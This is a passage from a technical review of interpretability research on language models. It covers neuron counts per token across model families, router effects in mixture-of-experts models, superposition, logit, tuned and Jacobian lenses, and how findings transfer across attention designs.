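| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling in size |
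|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | about 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | about 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | about 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | about 18% |

A larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on any one token, but the number it uses is higher. A full account of one prediction therefore gets longer, even if every neuron in it has a clear description. Someone who needs only the few neurons behind one answer may not need to examine the other 286,000, but someone who wants to rule out a hidden computation does.

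Models probably need fewer neurons than the study reports, and the number they need may grow more slowly with model size. The pruning rule ranks neurons by activation and ignores the length of the vector that each activation multiplies, so it may keep some neurons that have little effect. The limit on the rise in loss is also relative, which makes it stricter in absolute terms for larger models, since they start with lower loss. For example, the loss may rise by 0.087 in a small model that starts at 3.0, but by only 0.058 in a large model that starts at 2.0. Repeating the study with a fixed absolute limit would show how much this affects the results.

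The study also changes the headline figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but left the shared expert untouched. If the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai found, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. The arithmetic fits a shared expert with 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 0.18$$

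When all active neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent of them are required to keep the loss within the same limit. That is still sparse, but it is about one and a half times the share implied by the original figure.

### Is it the neuron or the router?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron computes only on the tokens that the router sends to its expert. Suppose an expert receives 1,000 tokens from a long text, and they consist of only 20 different words, mostly months and dates. The 50 tokens that most activate one of the expert's neurons can include at most 20 different words, even if the neuron's weights are random. A neuron in a dense model processes every token in the text, so its top 50 could all be different words. The expert's neuron looks more selective, but this may be because of which tokens the router sent to it.

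inneratom-ai checked this with a control. The measure of selectivity was how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations land on. Expert neurons looked unusually selective by this measure, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. The researchers then took the same tokens and sorted them into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together and knows nothing about the router's choices. Finally they measured the neurons' selectivity again, using these groups in place of the router's.

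In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked almost as selective when k-means groups of tokens replaced the router's groups. Replacing the groups should have removed most of the selectivity if it came from a special match between an expert's neurons and its tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping similar tokens together, which the router does before the expert's neurons compute anything.

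The researchers did not run this control on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. They note that the result may not carry over, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. Cammarata's estimate is for a dense model, Qwen3-32B. He reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, which would be surprising if the router caused the whole effect.

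Despite the control, "responds to months" may be an accurate account of a neuron's role in ordinary use, because an expert's neuron never receives the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But an explanation of that role has to include the router as well as the neuron, and fine-tuning only the router could change the role. A comparison between dense models and mixtures of experts also has to give both kinds of neuron similarly sorted text, or the mixture of experts will look cleaner simply because of its design.

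### Where there is pressure to share

The surveys don't rule out superposition in the rest of the network. Linsefors expects it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, and the sizes involved make this plausible. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream with only thousands of dimensions. That is too few dimensions for the neurons to all write in perpendicular directions, so some of these directions must overlap.

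Overlap has a cost. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. If a layer reads one feature of strength 1 while $k$ others of the same strength are active, their small contributions add up to random noise of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{4000}}$$

which is 0.1 for 40 other features and 0.32 for 400. An activation function can remove some of this noise by ignoring small values. If the neurons themselves also shared features, each MLP would add errors of its own, and the next layer would read them along with everything else. This is the interference that Linsefors objects to, and she thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the trouble.

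Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which is a difficulty for her view. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that models can do this by representing facts with combinations of neurons whose individual meanings are more general. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network can distinguish many more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron an unrelated second meaning. Whether this counts as superposition depends partly on how the term is defined, and Linsefors doubts that the concept is very useful in practice.

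### Text that might break the descriptions

A survey's results also depend on the text that researchers run through the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what the Goodfire team's prompts and documents contained. Researchers originally studied mechanisms to anticipate how models would behave in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on familiar text may not achieve this, and in the easiest cases an auditor could learn as much by reading the prompt.

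The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In one proposed experiment, a researcher would invent a random process with hidden states, give the model a list of recent observations and ask for the next one. No neuron could have learned that process in training, so a description such as "responds to Colorado" would be of little help.

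This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that the descriptions would fail. Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than the corpus did, but they wrote it to fit the descriptions. Unusual text not chosen with a particular neuron in mind would be more likely to reveal a function that the description leaves out. For safety, attempts to bypass safeguards seem the most important category to add, because an attacker can search for inputs that no ordinary corpus contains.

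Better-known researchers criticised the broader message of Cammarata's essay. MIT Technology Review gathered their reactions in October, before the November papers came out. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of that report, Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, whose group built the small networks in *AlgZoo*, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

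Potts's first complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, though they sound contradictory. Hilton's group could describe some neurons in the 432-parameter network but could not predict its accuracy well from its weights. Similarly, labelling 90 per cent of poles does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

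### Reading one layer with another's dictionary

Several of these surveys use lenses, so a lens that fails on a model can distort their results. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding maps (0, 1) to "France" and (1, 0) to "river". If the middle layers represent France as (1, 0) and a late block converts it to (0, 1), the logit lens outputs "river" for the middle layers because it applies the unembedding before that conversion.

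The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects this by learning a separate translation for every layer. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before the usual readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, the lens would learn to map (1, 0) to (0, 1) and would correctly show "France". However, the lens learns from correlations. If mentions of the Eiffel Tower usually precede "France", the lens may learn to read "France" from an activation that represents only the tower, even if the model computes its answer in another way.

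The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoids that error because it shows nothing for a direction the model doesn't use. But it is an average over many prompts. Suppose the late block converts (1, 0) to (0, 1) on half of the prompts and leaves it alone on the rest. The average matrix sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the lens shows a mixture of "France" and "river" on every prompt, which is right for none of them. If the block had converted (1, 0) on 90 per cent of the prompts used for fitting, the lens would have shown (0.1, 0.9) for the same model.

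Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives the same warning, that changing the text changes the lens. This is a set of experiments on open models that an AI system ran largely on its own for someone who says he is not an expert, so the numbers are provisional. It computes the vector that the Jacobian lens assigns to each of 4,096 common tokens at a given layer, and calls these vectors the layer's dictionary. To compare dictionaries from different layers or models, it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). With the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$, the method forms the table $K = VV^\top$, which records how similar every token's vector is to every other's, and then takes the cosine similarity of two such tables:

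$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

Rotating all the vectors changes $V$ to $VQ$, but $VQQ^\top V^\top$ is still $VV^\top$, so this comparison passes the rotation test. Two independent fits to the same model scored about 0.997, while two different models compared at the same relative depth scored about 0.5 to 0.7. The two models' dictionaries are related, but a researcher can't assume that a direction has the same neighbours in both.

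When compared with each other, the layers within one model formed three blocks, one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Although the middle layers are similar to one another, the logit lens could fail there because they don't share the output layers' coordinates.

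The words in a dictionary also overlap. Elie estimates the number of directions in use with the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th independent direction:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance count as 2 effective directions, while two with variances of 3 and 1 count as 16/10, or 1.6. In the middle layers, the 4,096 tokens used between 200 and 600 effective directions. A readout that lists "fake", "false" and "fictional" may therefore be one piece of evidence rather than three.

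In one experiment, short test sequences made the middle layers' influence on the output appear to last longer than it did. In sequences of 128 tokens, the influence seemed almost as strong 96 tokens later as 12 tokens later, which suggested that the model was retaining information. But in sequences that short, only tokens near the start could be used to measure the longer distances. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the ratio of the effect at 96 tokens to the effect at 12 fell from 0.56 to 0.26 in a Qwen model, and the influence kept declining with distance.

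There are now enough kinds of lens that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) refers readers to a decision table for choosing one. The post defines a lens loosely, as anything that turns activations into somewhat readable output that may be causally relevant. Output can meet this definition without being causally relevant, so researchers still have to intervene on the model to check.

### Other kinds of attention, and models without it

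Few surveys compare a single method across attention designs. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by one researcher, does so for two methods of finding the layer that matters most for a concept such as negation or deception. The first picks the layer where the activations for a concept and its opposite are furthest apart. The second follows the concept's direction through the network and picks the layer where it stops rotating. Henry removed the concept at each layer and measured how much of the separation remained. In GPT-2 XL, removing negation at the point of greatest separation left 59 per cent, while removing it one layer after that zone, where the direction had settled, left 31 per cent.

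The later layer did more damage in 304 of 442 pairs of a model and a concept, or 68.8 per cent. It did so in 73.7 per cent of pairs for models with ordinary multi-head attention, but in 63.9 per cent for models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation. In Google's Gemma models the figure was only 44.1 per cent, which is worse than chance. Henry reports that concepts in Gemma settle at its last layer of global attention, which can draw on the whole text so far.

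A researcher who had tested the method only on older models would have recommended the wrong layer for Gemma. The reason for the advantage is less certain, because removing a direction later leaves fewer layers to rebuild it, so a later ablation may do more damage whether or not the concept has "settled" there. Comparing the chosen layer with others at the same distance from the peak would help test this. The GPT-2 XL figures also measure how far apart the activations remain, which may not match the change in the model's answers.

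Larger departures from the standard transformer would affect the tools in more basic ways. A looped transformer runs a token through the same layers several times, so each neuron has several activations per token, and a description of that neuron may hold on one pass but not the next. A fully recurrent model carries information forward in a stored state instead of looking back with attention, so it has no attention map to read, and a lens applied to the current activation can miss what the state holds. Diffusion language models fill in or revise many tokens over repeated steps, so "the next token", which the logit lens is supposed to predict, no longer has a single meaning.

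Sparse activations and fixed output vectors could persist through most of these changes, because they come from the MLP. testingthewaters thinks it is fairly reasonable to expect at least some of Goodfire's findings to transfer, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm, but notes that nobody outside the companies that build models with undisclosed architectures knows whether the techniques work on them. A survey of open models is therefore indirect evidence at best for an auditor of such a model.

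### Models that differ in everything at once

Even a large survey can't show which design choice caused a difference, because released models rarely differ in only one. Henry's models with grouped-query attention also differ from the others in developer, year, data, size and training recipe, any of which could explain the lower figure.

Differences in neuron counts between model families are also hard to explain. The Granite model with 2 billion parameters needs about 121,000 neurons per token, more than the 105,000 of an OLMo model with 7 billion. Family can therefore affect the count more than a threefold difference in size, but the survey gives no way to tell whether the cause is layer width, training data or something else. Comparing models within a family helps because they share much of their design and training, but larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. For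 the two Granite mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai attributes most of the increase in neuron count to the extra layers.

Surveying more models would make the averages more precise but would not remove this ambiguity. If developers tend to adopt gated neurons, grouped-query attention and longer training at about the same time, a hundred recent models will share all three, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of choices that always occur together. Researchers would need models that have some of these features without the others. The most direct way to get them would be to train a pair of small models that differ only in the suspected choice, and researchers can use the survey to decide which pair to train.
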